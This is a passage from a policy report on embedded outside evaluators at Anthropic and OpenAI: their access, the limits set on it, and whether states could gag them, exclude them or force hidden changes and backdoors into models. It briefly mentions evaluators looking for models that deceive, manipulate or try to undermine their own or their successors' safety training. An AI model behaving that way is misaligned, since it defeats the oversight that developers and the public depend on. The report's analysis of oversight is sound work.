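Anthropic has so far gone further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public.

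The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The first two exclusions matter most for compulsion orders. Without customer data, evaluators would struggle to notice the company forwarding conversations to a government. A company would also ask its lawyers about an order, so many documents discussing it would probably be privileged.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

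OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors.

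These evaluators are looking for models that act against the company's wishes, whereas the company would make a compelled change deliberately. But some of the evidence is the same. Depending on the project, the evaluators can examine checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo might therefore find training examples that nobody can explain, if the agreed scope includes them.

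Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list could therefore hint at a secret order only with her employer's knowledge. OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

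In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking the company first.

### Whether a state could gag or exclude them

No government is publicly known to have silenced or excluded an embedded evaluator, but existing laws would probably allow it. The British duty of silence covers anyone who works for the recipient's business. It might therefore cover an evaluator who has a desk, a company laptop and an agreement with the company, even though she is independent. The Australian offence expressly covers a provider's contractors.

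A state could also keep the evaluators uninformed by telling the company to withhold the work from anyone without a security clearance. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI's terms with Apollo already let OpenAI withhold information because of security risks, although it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Nationality rules could have a similar effect. The American letter of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, so it would presumably have barred foreign evaluators too.

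The best protection against quiet exclusion is the evaluators' right to describe what they could not see. For example, in another METR project at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about these redactions and explain which conclusions depended on the missing material.

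If a company suddenly closed one training run to its evaluators, the evaluators could use the same contractual right to report the closure. Readers might then suspect a secret order, as they do when a warrant canary disappears. But the contract would not override a legal ban on revealing that an order exists, and it would be equally plausible that the company closed the run to protect a trade secret.

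### When the government is both author and auditor

Governments also run their own tests of AI models. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, whose export-control bureau sent the June letter to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has good reason to search models for loyalties to China or to an AI company, but little reason to search for loyalties to itself.

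The executive branch could also influence developers without giving an order, because it buys their products, decides on export licences for the chips they need and enforces competition law. A developer that knows what its government evaluator prefers may adjust the model without waiting for a demand. There would then be no order for a court or whistleblower to reveal.

Britain has a similar problem. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the same government as the Home Office. A Judicial Commissioner would have to approve a capability notice and would therefore know about the change, but would review the minister's decision rather than test what the model does.

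The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. The evaluator would test the models that officials use and report its findings to Congress. To find compelled changes, it would also need security-cleared staff and a legal right to see secret orders. If it lacked that right, a company could obey a gag order by withholding the relevant records.

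The foundation adds that developers would benefit because they could truthfully tell officials that nobody could insert a backdoor undetected. The experiments with planted objectives do not support such a strong claim, but an official may be less willing to demand a hidden change if someone who does not work for the president is likely to look for it.
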